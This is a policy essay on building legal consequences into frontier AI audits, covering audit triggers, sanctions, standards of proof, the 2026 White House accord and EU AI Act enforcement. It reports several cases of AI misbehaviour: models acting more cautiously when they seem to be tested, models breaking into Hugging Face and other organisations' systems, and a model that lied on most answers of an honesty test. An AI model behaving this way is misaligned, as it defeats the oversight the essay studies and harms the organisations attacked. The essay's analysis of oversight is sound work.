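# Designing Consequences into Mandatory Frontier AI Audits

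## What a frontier AI audit is and how it can lead to a consequence

A frontier AI audit is an outside examination of how a developer, meaning a company that trains frontier models, keeps those models safe and secure. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and US law usually defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. For most of the industry's short history, developers have evaluated their own technology, and everyone else has had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

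Lawmakers have begun to change that. Illinois has an audit law, the EU AI Act places duties on the same companies, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full name. Someone also has to decide what happens when the auditor finds a serious problem and the developer would rather carry on, which is harder than requiring an audit.

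The most detailed proposal for what auditors should do comes from 48 authors, several of whom work for organisations that test or certify AI and would gain from more auditing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the practice as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

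- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour by the AI system itself, such as pursuing the wrong goal
- theft of models or user data
- social harms that build up over time, such as addiction to AI

They also want auditors to look at the whole company, not only the product on sale. A model that no customer has used can still do harm if the company's information security is weak or people inside the company use the model carelessly.

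### Who takes part

The developer holds nearly all the evidence and usually pays for the audit. The auditor, a private firm or a non-profit, gathers evidence and draws conclusions. The regulator is the public authority that can demand a response. A court becomes involved when the regulator needs an order it cannot issue alone, or when the developer contests an order. The public is affected by the results but sees the least evidence. It includes the customers, investors and insurers who have to decide how much to trust the model.

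In practice, these roles are less separate than they look. Developers today mostly grant access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues note that this gives developers substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments.

### From access to response

Suppose a developer is a few weeks from releasing a new model. Its safety framework, meaning its own published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, commits it to testing every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and holding back any that scores too high. An auditor arrives to check whether the developer has kept this commitment.

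An audit depends first on access. The auditor may need to examine the model's internals, its training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions, and to interview staff. Developers have fair reasons to guard some of this, and one compromise, borrowed from other industries, is to show the most sensitive material on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has done about 30 audits of AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors most need people to talk to, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

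Daily contact with a company's staff can make auditors less independent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and a right to publish. Chiodo objected that auditors with a desk, a badge and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Neither offers data for this, but the worry is an old one in auditing, and it is more serious if an unfavourable report could stop those friends from launching their product.

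What an auditor can conclude depends on how much it had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this visible. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general, with AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but nobody can yet perform an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

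A clean report at today's levels cannot rule out that the developer hid something, and an adverse report may rest on facts the auditor could not independently confirm. The weaker the evidence, the harder it will be to defend a severe sanction based on it alone.

If the auditor in the invented case does get good access, the next step is to compare the evidence with a standard and reach a finding, which is a conclusion that something is deficient and a statement of how serious it is. The audited model can make this harder by behaving differently when tested. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason at greater length and more critically, when the user appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, so they do not justify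 abandoning all testing, but a good test result may overstate how carefully the model behaves elsewhere. Newer models also no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised the tester. Chiodo would sample models' behaviour when they do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling is sufficient, since it reveals problems only after they have occurred.

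Audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding come with the assumptions it depends on and expire when those assumptions no longer hold. They would combine periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. By the time a regulator has an order ready, the developer may be able to argue, truthfully, that the model in the report no longer exists.

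The auditor then drafts a report. A fair procedure lets the developer meet the auditor to correct factual errors in the draft, but the developer can also use that meeting to pressure the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who finds a serious cybersecurity weakness in a frontier model and a developer who disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in strict rules on who may do this work, but the scenario is ordinary. If the auditor gives way, the result is softening, in which the report presents a problem as milder than the evidence warrants or leaves it out.

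An audit's effect depends on who reads the report as well as on what it contains. Brundage and colleagues envisage a full version for the board, the executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version for everyone else. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A regulator who receives only the redacted version knows roughly as much as the public and will struggle to justify any order.

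The last stage is the response. Under a law with consequences, certain findings or certain conduct, such as refusing access, count as a trigger that allows a sanction. Usually the auditor or the regulator first tells the developer to take corrective action, which is a specific change within a set time. In the invented case, this might be to repeat the cyberattack tests properly before release. If the developer refuses or misses the deadline, the regulator imposes a sanction or asks a court for one, and the developer may contest it. Each of these steps takes time, and the launch in the invented case is still only weeks away.

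### Keeping every promise in a weak framework

A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what it promised in its own safety framework. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, whatever the developer promised.

In the invented case, a compliance audit and an adequacy audit can reach very different results. Suppose the framework commits the developer to putting 100 questions about known software flaws to each new model, and to holding back any model that answers more than 90 correctly. The new model answers 62 correctly. The staff ran the test on the right version, before release, and recorded the score honestly, so a compliance audit produces no finding. An auditor assessing adequacy makes a serious finding from the same file, even though the developer kept every commitment. A written quiz is weak evidence of whether the model, working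 on its own with software tools, could break into a company's network. Nobody at the developer can explain why the limit is 90, and the framework has no rule for use of the model inside the company before release.

A developer can also break its promise and still be safer than one that kept a weaker promise. For example, a developer with a demanding framework might promise a month of expert attack testing and stop after 25 days. If the law punishes only broken promises, that developer's lawyers will advise it to promise less next time.

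Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to verify what a company claims and to judge its practices against its own stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. Best practice is the difficult benchmark, because Krywko reports that no standard exists yet even for what a rigorous audit involves. If an auditor finds that a developer broke its own commitments, those commitments are the evidence against it. If the auditor instead finds that the developer's practices are inadequate, the developer can reply that this is only an opinion, and a judge might well sympathise until there are agreed standards. Compliance audits are therefore easier to enforce, but a developer can pass one by setting itself low standards, and this tension affects every choice of sanction.

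### The White House accord: audits without legal consequences

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, an accord that calls for audits but attaches no legal consequence to them. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list as SpaceX. The accord has four layers, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models for dangers such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; have an internal team make sure the controls work; bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator; and have an independent board committee receive the reports and make sure the problems are fixed.

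The signatories call this "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as calls to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

Two months later, on 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the resulting deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent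 board committee. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The December deadline is for hiring auditors, who have no deadline to finish their work, so a company can meet its commitment on the day it signs a contract. The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. The parties have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the same meeting.

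The auditor's brief has a less obvious limit. The auditor must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Read literally, this is much closer to a compliance audit than to an adequacy assessment, and the developer with the 100-question quiz would pass.

Suppose the auditor goes further anyway and reports to the board committee that the quiz is worthless. A conscientious committee would insist on better tests. But if the directors side with the executives and the model is released on schedule, the company has broken no law by ignoring the finding, and the accord gives no regulator or court a role in what happens next. The auditor can protest, but may lose the client by doing so.

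The accord is still useful. It gives auditors access within weeks, while a statute might take years, and the signatories accept in the text that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. If Congress does so, it will start with working contracts and some experience of what auditors can find, but it will still have to add the consequences.

### Five consequences and four tests

The main options for a lawmaker are these:

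- A stop order is a binding order by a regulator or court to suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model.
- Withdrawal of a licence takes away a government permission without which a company may not carry on the licensed activity.
- A turnover-scaled fine has a ceiling set as a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, so that it grows with the company.
- Personal liability makes named executives answer for a failure with their own money, position or, at the extreme, liberty.
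- Publication puts the finding before customers, investors and the public, and leaves the pressure to them.

The first test of these consequences is whether they change a developer's behaviour, and severity is a poor guide to that. A developer weighs the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability that a regulator imposes it. A $100 million fine with a one-in-twenty chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $5 million, so a company that would earn more than that by launching early has no financial reason to wait.

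It must also be possible to impose the consequence quickly, because audit findings can go out of date within weeks. A sanction imposed after two years of procedure may still deter other developers, but it will not prevent the audited model from doing harm.

The regulator should expect a wealthy developer to challenge a consequence in court. It will then have to show what the auditor saw, which rule or standard the developer fell short of, and why the response was proportionate. Low assurance levels and the lack of agreed standards make this harder, most of all when the finding is about adequacy.

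The last test is whether the consequence keeps auditors candid. An auditor who knows that the word "serious" will halt a client's most valuable product has a strong reason to write "moderate" instead. This test can conflict with the others, because a sanction heavy enough to change the developer's behavior and quick enough to matter also gives the developer the most reason to pressure the auditor before the report is final.

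## Deciding which findings carry a consequence

A regulator can impose a consequence only for something it can prove, so legislators have to choose the triggers before they set the penalties. There are seven possible triggers, ranging roughly from those a regulator can prove by checking a date to those that require a forecast.

### Seven triggers, from the easiest to prove to the hardest

A missing audit is the simplest case, because the regulator only has to check whether a signed report exists by the deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires annual audits from 2028, bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and requires the auditor to have experience with frontier model safety. A developer that hired an obliging consultancy could still claim to have been audited, and the dispute would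 then be about the auditor's qualifications.

The evidence for a refusal of access is the auditor's written request and the developer's answer. Few developers will refuse outright, but the Illinois law lets them ban note-taking and insist on review at their own premises, so the two sides will argue about whether a restriction protected a secret or hid a problem. The FRONTIER Act, the House of Representatives bill, would require the licensed auditor's report to describe every material limit on access, which would at least create a record. The penalty for refusal also has to be as heavy as the penalty for whatever the files might reveal, or a developer with something to hide does better by refusing.

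To prove that a developer's published statement was false, the regulator compares it with the developer's test logs and internal messages. The developer will usually dispute what the statement meant or what its staff knew at the time. The Illinois General Assembly excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, so a test result that an engineer sent to a manager before publication could decide the case.

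Comparing two documents is not always enough to establish whether a developer has departed from its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it placed in the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against the model's acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test of that ability and relied on proxy tests and its own experts. An auditor would have to decide what OpenAI's wording meant and then how autonomous the model was, with OpenAI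 holding the tests.

Inadequacy is harder still, because the evidence is expert judgement. An auditor might point to attacks that the framework never tests for, or to safeguards that failed when someone tried to get round them. The developer will bring its own experts, and next year's auditor may disagree with this year's. The FRONTIER Act defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. To apply this definition, an auditor would have to estimate the benefits of a model that few people have used and the chance of a disaster with no precedent. The definition also allows a model to be more dangerous if it is more useful.

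Failure to make an ordered correction is easy to prove if the order was specific. If the regulator told the developer to repeat a named test by 1 March, it can check whether there is a result by that date. This trigger comes late in the sequence only because any dispute about the underlying finding carries over to it. A developer that never accepted the finding may challenge the order, or make a different change and claim it is equivalent.

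To establish imminent danger, the regulator has to prove something that has not happened yet. The evidence is test results, incident logs and signs that safeguards are failing, which the developer and the government's testers may interpret differently. The FRONTIER Act defines the danger as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", without specifying a number of days or a probability. Outsiders can also dispute whether a danger exists. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that one of them seemed to have met OpenAI's own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Calvin was relying on the published framework and did not have OpenAI's test results.

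### Why punishing broken promises rewards weak ones

If developers are penalized for departing from their own frameworks, every precise promise becomes a liability. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an example involving xAI, though it comes from the Midas Project, a party to these disputes. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the rule did not cover coding models. Outsiders could see the conflict only because xAI had published a number. If it had promised only to take honesty into account, an auditor would have had nothing to report. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, finds such vague wording in existing frameworks,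 for instance "we may also solicit external expert input", and concludes that nobody can meaningfully audit it.

Anthropic's conduct suggests that companies have noticed. Gallagher reports that just before California's law made published frameworks binding, Anthropic issued a separate, much thinner framework for legal compliance and left its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In February 2026 it dropped the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. That pressure arose without any fine. These few cases are consistent with one another, but they can't establish how the whole industry will behave.

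A law could instead punish inadequacy, but the lack of accepted standards makes this a serious problem. Trade groups opposed the Illinois law as premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or accepted safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considered this argument weak, partly because Illinois requires only a compliance audit. The argument would be strong against a fine for inadequacy. The policy analyst Dean Ball goes further, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define optimal standards at all.

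Lawmakers have three main ways to respond. One is to set the minimum content of a framework by rule. The Illinois law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, but a developer can describe a weak approach to all ten. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official write minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. Such a rule helps if it requires things an auditor can check, such as a stated limit for each danger, a test that measures it and a fixed response when a model exceeds it. An auditor could then catch a framework with no limit, but could not use the rule to judge whether a limit of 90 correct answers out of 100 was the right one.

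Lawmakers can also make developers justify changes that weaken a framework. Illinois and the House bill both require a published justification within 30 days of a material change, so the explanation can come after the change, and neither text requires that anyone approve it. A stronger version would keep the old framework binding until the auditor had commented on the new one, though this would not fix a framework that was weak from the start.

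The most promising option is to penalize a developer for failing to correct a fault, not for the finding itself. After a finding of inadequacy, the regulator orders a specific change by a set date and fines the developer only if it misses that date. Any court dispute is then about whether the developer did what the order required, not whether its framework was good enough, and the auditor has less reason to soften its findings. However, the developer goes unpunished the first time each fault is found, and the danger remains until the fault is corrected, so the regulator still needs an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act goes only part of the way. The developer must tell its auditor in writing within 14 days what it has done or intends to do, and the auditor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. But the penalties are for not replying or for misrepresenting the facts. Unless later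 regulations add more, a developer could honestly reply that it will do very little and face no penalty.

An adequacy trigger can also depend on how the developer reached its decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) would have reviewers ask whether a company disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. Under that test, a regulator would only have to show that someone objected and that the developer went ahead with no written reason, not that a limit of 90 was wrong. A well-documented bad decision could still pass, but a regulator could use this trigger before anyone agrees on technical standards.

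### How sure the regulator must be

A standard of proof is how certain a decision-maker must be before acting. If it is too low, the regulator suspends safe models, and if it is too high, dangerous ones go ahead.

Suppose auditors examine 100 new models, and 4 of them are dangerous, meaning that each would cause $10 billion of harm if released. The auditors flag 3 of those 4, along with 12 of the 96 safe models. The regulator suspends every flagged model for three months. Each suspension costs the developer and its customers $500 million, whether or not the model is dangerous, and gives the developer time to fix any real fault.

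| | The model is dangerous | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The regulator suspends it** | 3 models: each delay costs $0.5 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm | False alarm, 12 models: each delay costs $0.5 billion and prevents nothing |
| **The regulator lets it go ahead** | Missed danger, 1 model: $10 billion of harm | 84 models: no cost |

Only 3 of the 15 alarms are correct, so each has a 20% chance of being correct. Under the usual civil standard, "more likely than not", the regulator could not order a suspension in any of the 15 cases. Yet ordering one in every case costs $7.5 billion and prevents $30 billion of harm. Suspension is worth its cost whenever the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the delay divided by the harm it prevents, which here is $0.5 billion ÷ $10 billion, or 5%.

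The break-even probability depends on the consequence and, heavily, on the harm. A two-week pause that costs $80 million is worthwhile above a probability of 0.8%, while a permanent ban that costs $8 billion needs 80%. If the harm is only $1 billion, the property damage threshold for catastrophe in both US texts, the break-even for a three-month suspension rises to 50%, and the ordinary civil standard is about right. If a rival would probably release an equally dangerous model anyway, suspension prevents less harm and the break-even rises again. All these figures are invented, and nobody yet knows how often frontier auditors raise false alarms. Even so, a single standard for every sanction is hard to defend. Weak evidence can justify a short, reversible pause. A fine punishes something that has already happened, so the regulator can usually wait for better proof, and a prison sentence should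 require the criminal standard.

Developers already reason this way when precautions impose little burden. OpenAI applied its high-risk cybersecurity safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act also raises the standard the government must meet in steps. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional emergency order on a "preliminary determination", but a final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. A court could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The bill does not define "adequate evidence", and a developer's lawyers would surely argue that it means more likely than not. Congress could rule out that reading by telling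 the secretary to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the cost of the order.

### Whether self-reporting should earn leniency

A developer's staff work with the model every day, while an auditor may visit once a year, so the staff will often find a fault first. If reporting it brings the full penalty, they have a reason to keep quiet, or not to look.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that disclose and correct their own violations. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004), the EPA's Audit Policy splits a fine into one part that takes back what the company gained by breaking the rule and another that punishes the gravity of the violation. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 21 days without prompting, corrected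 it within 60 days and took steps to prevent a repeat. A company that found the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions gets 75% off the gravity part. The policy excludes repeated violations and any that caused or may cause serious harm.

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had used the EPA's audit policy to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Most of the violations were minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico examined about 3,400 self-reported violations and found that 91.5% concerned reporting or record-keeping, compared with 17.0% of those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. GTE alone disclosed 511 violations, for failing to notify the authorities of batteries containing sulfuric acid at its telephone sites. Fines for self-reported violations were also smaller, even before any discount. Companies with serious leaks may have stayed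 silent, or inspectors may have concentrated on leaks. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but a regulator would be unwise to treat a large number of disclosures as a success.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that committed to police themselves went on to have, on average, fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for facilities with clean records, but there was none for those with poor records. However, according to a summary of an EPA-funded research project, studies suggest the policy does not improve compliance rates. On this evidence, leniency may help careful companies do better, but there is little reason to inspect the others less.

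The EPA's conditions would fit frontier AI awkwardly, as the OpenAI incident of 2026 shows. According to KQED, OpenAI did not disclose its models' attack until days after Hugging Face had revealed the breach, so its lawyers would have to argue that the report was voluntary. The 21-day limit would also be hard to apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If the 21 days began in May, OpenAI reported far too late. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. A leniency rule should reward that kind of search, even though a rival's disclosure prompted it.

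A frontier AI law would also have to drop the exclusion for violations that "may cause" serious harm, because the regulator most needs reports of those violations. It could instead deny leniency only when serious harm has already occurred. Some announcements should carry no penalty. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. Reaching a threshold does not break a promise, and fining a company for admitting it would bring back the pressure that Karnofsky described.

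Any discount should apply only to the punitive part of a fine. A developer that reports a dangerous model must still fix it, and the regulator must remain free to suspend the model in the meantime.

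## What the EU AI Act provides

The EU AI Act does not require an outside audit of frontier models. Developers, which the Act calls providers, must evaluate their own models, and the European Commission may examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to make changes or take the model off the EU market, and it can impose a fine. Unlike the White House accord, which has auditors but no legal consequences, the Act provides for consequences but doesn't oblige anyone to carry out the examination that would lead to them.

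### Self-assessment and the Code of Practice

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which include frontier models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes this as a risk of large-scale harm, such as through biological incidents, cyber offence or loss of control. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

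These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could not enforce them until August 2026. Models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, so the AI Office still cannot enforce the duties for some older models.

Article 55 does not require developers to use outside evaluators. The Act's preamble accepts either internal or independent external testing, so a company can comply using only its own staff. The main commitment to external testing is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they will meet the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to running their own tests. The Code makes exceptions for a model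 similar to one already shown to be safe and for a company that searched for qualified evaluators but found none.

The exception for failed searches could matter a lot, because who counts as qualified is still unsettled. The AI Office held a workshop on the question, which it wrote up in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and has since sought expert input on "embedded evaluations" of general-purpose AI models. The Code requires less than a full audit, because even qualified evaluators only test a model and do not examine the whole company or give an opinion on its safety framework.

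Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that under the Commission's guidelines, signatories receive more trust, while other developers can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a developer's Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but the Act does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. A developer that signed the Code and broke its commitments might be fined more than one that never signed.

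In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, together with some members of the European Parliament and researchers, criticize the Act for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

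### Requests for information, evaluations and measures

The AI Office prefers to start with an informal "technical compliance dialogue". If that does not resolve its concerns, it can use formal powers, which the Act lists in order of increasing severity.

Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, the Commission may ask developers for the documents that the Act makes them keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

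Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so to check compliance if the information it already has is insufficient, so it normally has to send questions first. It can also do so to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The Office may carry out the evaluation itself or appoint outsiders. These evaluations are the closest the Act comes to a frontier AI audit, but the Office is not required to conduct them, so a model could stay on sale for years without one.

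If the Commission does evaluate a model, it can demand very deep access. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to request:

- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces
- access to the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

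The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Private auditors can rarely insist on anything like this.

The appointed experts also depend less on the developer, because the Commission chooses them. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, and this leniency may be unavoidable because the field is so small. The developer can object to an expert but has no veto.

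The last step before a fine is a request for measures under Article 93. The Commission may ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that ignores the request.

The clause on basic duties refers to Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. For safety, the Commission has to use the clause on reducing risk, which requires an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so a literal reading lets the Commission ask for a model to be withdrawn from the market without the evaluation it would need to ask for better safeguards. The Commission would still have to show that withdrawal was "necessary and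 appropriate", and a court would probably ask why it had not tried something milder.

A developer of a systemic-risk model can avoid such a request by offering commitments. The Commission may make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Settling this way corrects a fault without a long dispute over whether the developer broke the law. The danger is that the Commission accepts vague promises in order to close a difficult case. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen a case if the developer breaks its commitments, if the measures do not work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

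### Fines and the developer's rights

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. It is unclear whether 3% is enough to deter such a company.

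The Commission has to show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, which could be difficult after an unfamiliar kind of failure. For example, OpenAI's engineers did not recognise what the unauthorised traffic of May 2026 meant. OpenAI would presumably call this an honest mistake, and the Commission would ask why nobody followed up on the traffic.

A developer can be fined for obstruction even if its model is safe. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that withholding information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own". Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these offences, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the text in force sets the same 3% ceiling for all of them. A developer therefore cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence, although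 the Commission might still fine it less for withholding evidence than for a dangerous model.

Measured against the seven triggers that a lawmaker could choose from, the Act covers some well and others hardly at all:

| Trigger | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| Missing audit | Nothing, because the Act requires no audit |
| Refusal of access | A fine |
| False statement | A fine if the developer misleads the Commission; Article 101 does not mention statements to the public |
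| Departure from the developer's own framework | No fine for the departure alone; the Commission must prove a breach of the Act |
| Inadequate safeguards | A fine for breaching Article 55, or a request to reduce the risk after an evaluation |
| Failure to make an ordered correction | A fine for not carrying out a requested measure |
| Imminent danger | Interim measures, if the developer also appears to have broken the Act |

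In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. Such an order can keep a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on first examination. That standard is sensible for a short pause, but the regulation sets no maximum length. The Commission would have no basis for an interim order if a developer had complied fully with the Act and its model still proved dangerous.

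The power to order interim measures may also be open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention such measures, and a developer could argue that a regulation on procedure cannot create a new power to keep products off the market. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to base any fine on the underlying breach. No court has considered either point.

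The developer has procedural rights at each stage. *Article 94*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the rights in the EU's 2019 rules on product safety checks. Those rules require the authority to give its reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, to hear the developer first, with at least ten working days to respond. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, but some confidential material is open only to its outside lawyers and experts. It can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

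The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. A request for information restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, and court proceedings pause it. The Commission has no deadline for finishing a case. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission opened cases against X, TikTok and others fairly quickly, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

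### Certificates for high-risk systems

For some other products, the Act gives an outside assessor real power. It classes AI systems as high-risk if their errors could seriously harm people, for instance in hiring or medical devices. Companies may assess many of these systems themselves, but others need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to check them. Certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*.

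If the notified body finds that a system no longer meets the Act's requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the company corrects the fault by a deadline that the body sets. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44* gives the full wording, which also requires the body to state its reasons, respect proportionality and offer an appeal. Three differences from the rules for frontier models stand out:

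- The company needs the certificate before it can sell, so without one it has to stop. The developer of a frontier model needs no permission, and the Commission has to build a case against it.
- The notified body "shall" act on its finding, while the Commission "may".
- The assessor imposes the consequence itself, without waiting for a regulator.

This arrangement is quicker, and it penalizes a failure to correct a fault more than the fault itself. But it gives the assessor a reason to soften its findings. The Act provides some supervision by requiring notified bodies to report every suspended, withdrawn or refused certificate to the national authority. If a body loses its approval, the authority can also make it withdraw certificates it should not have issued.

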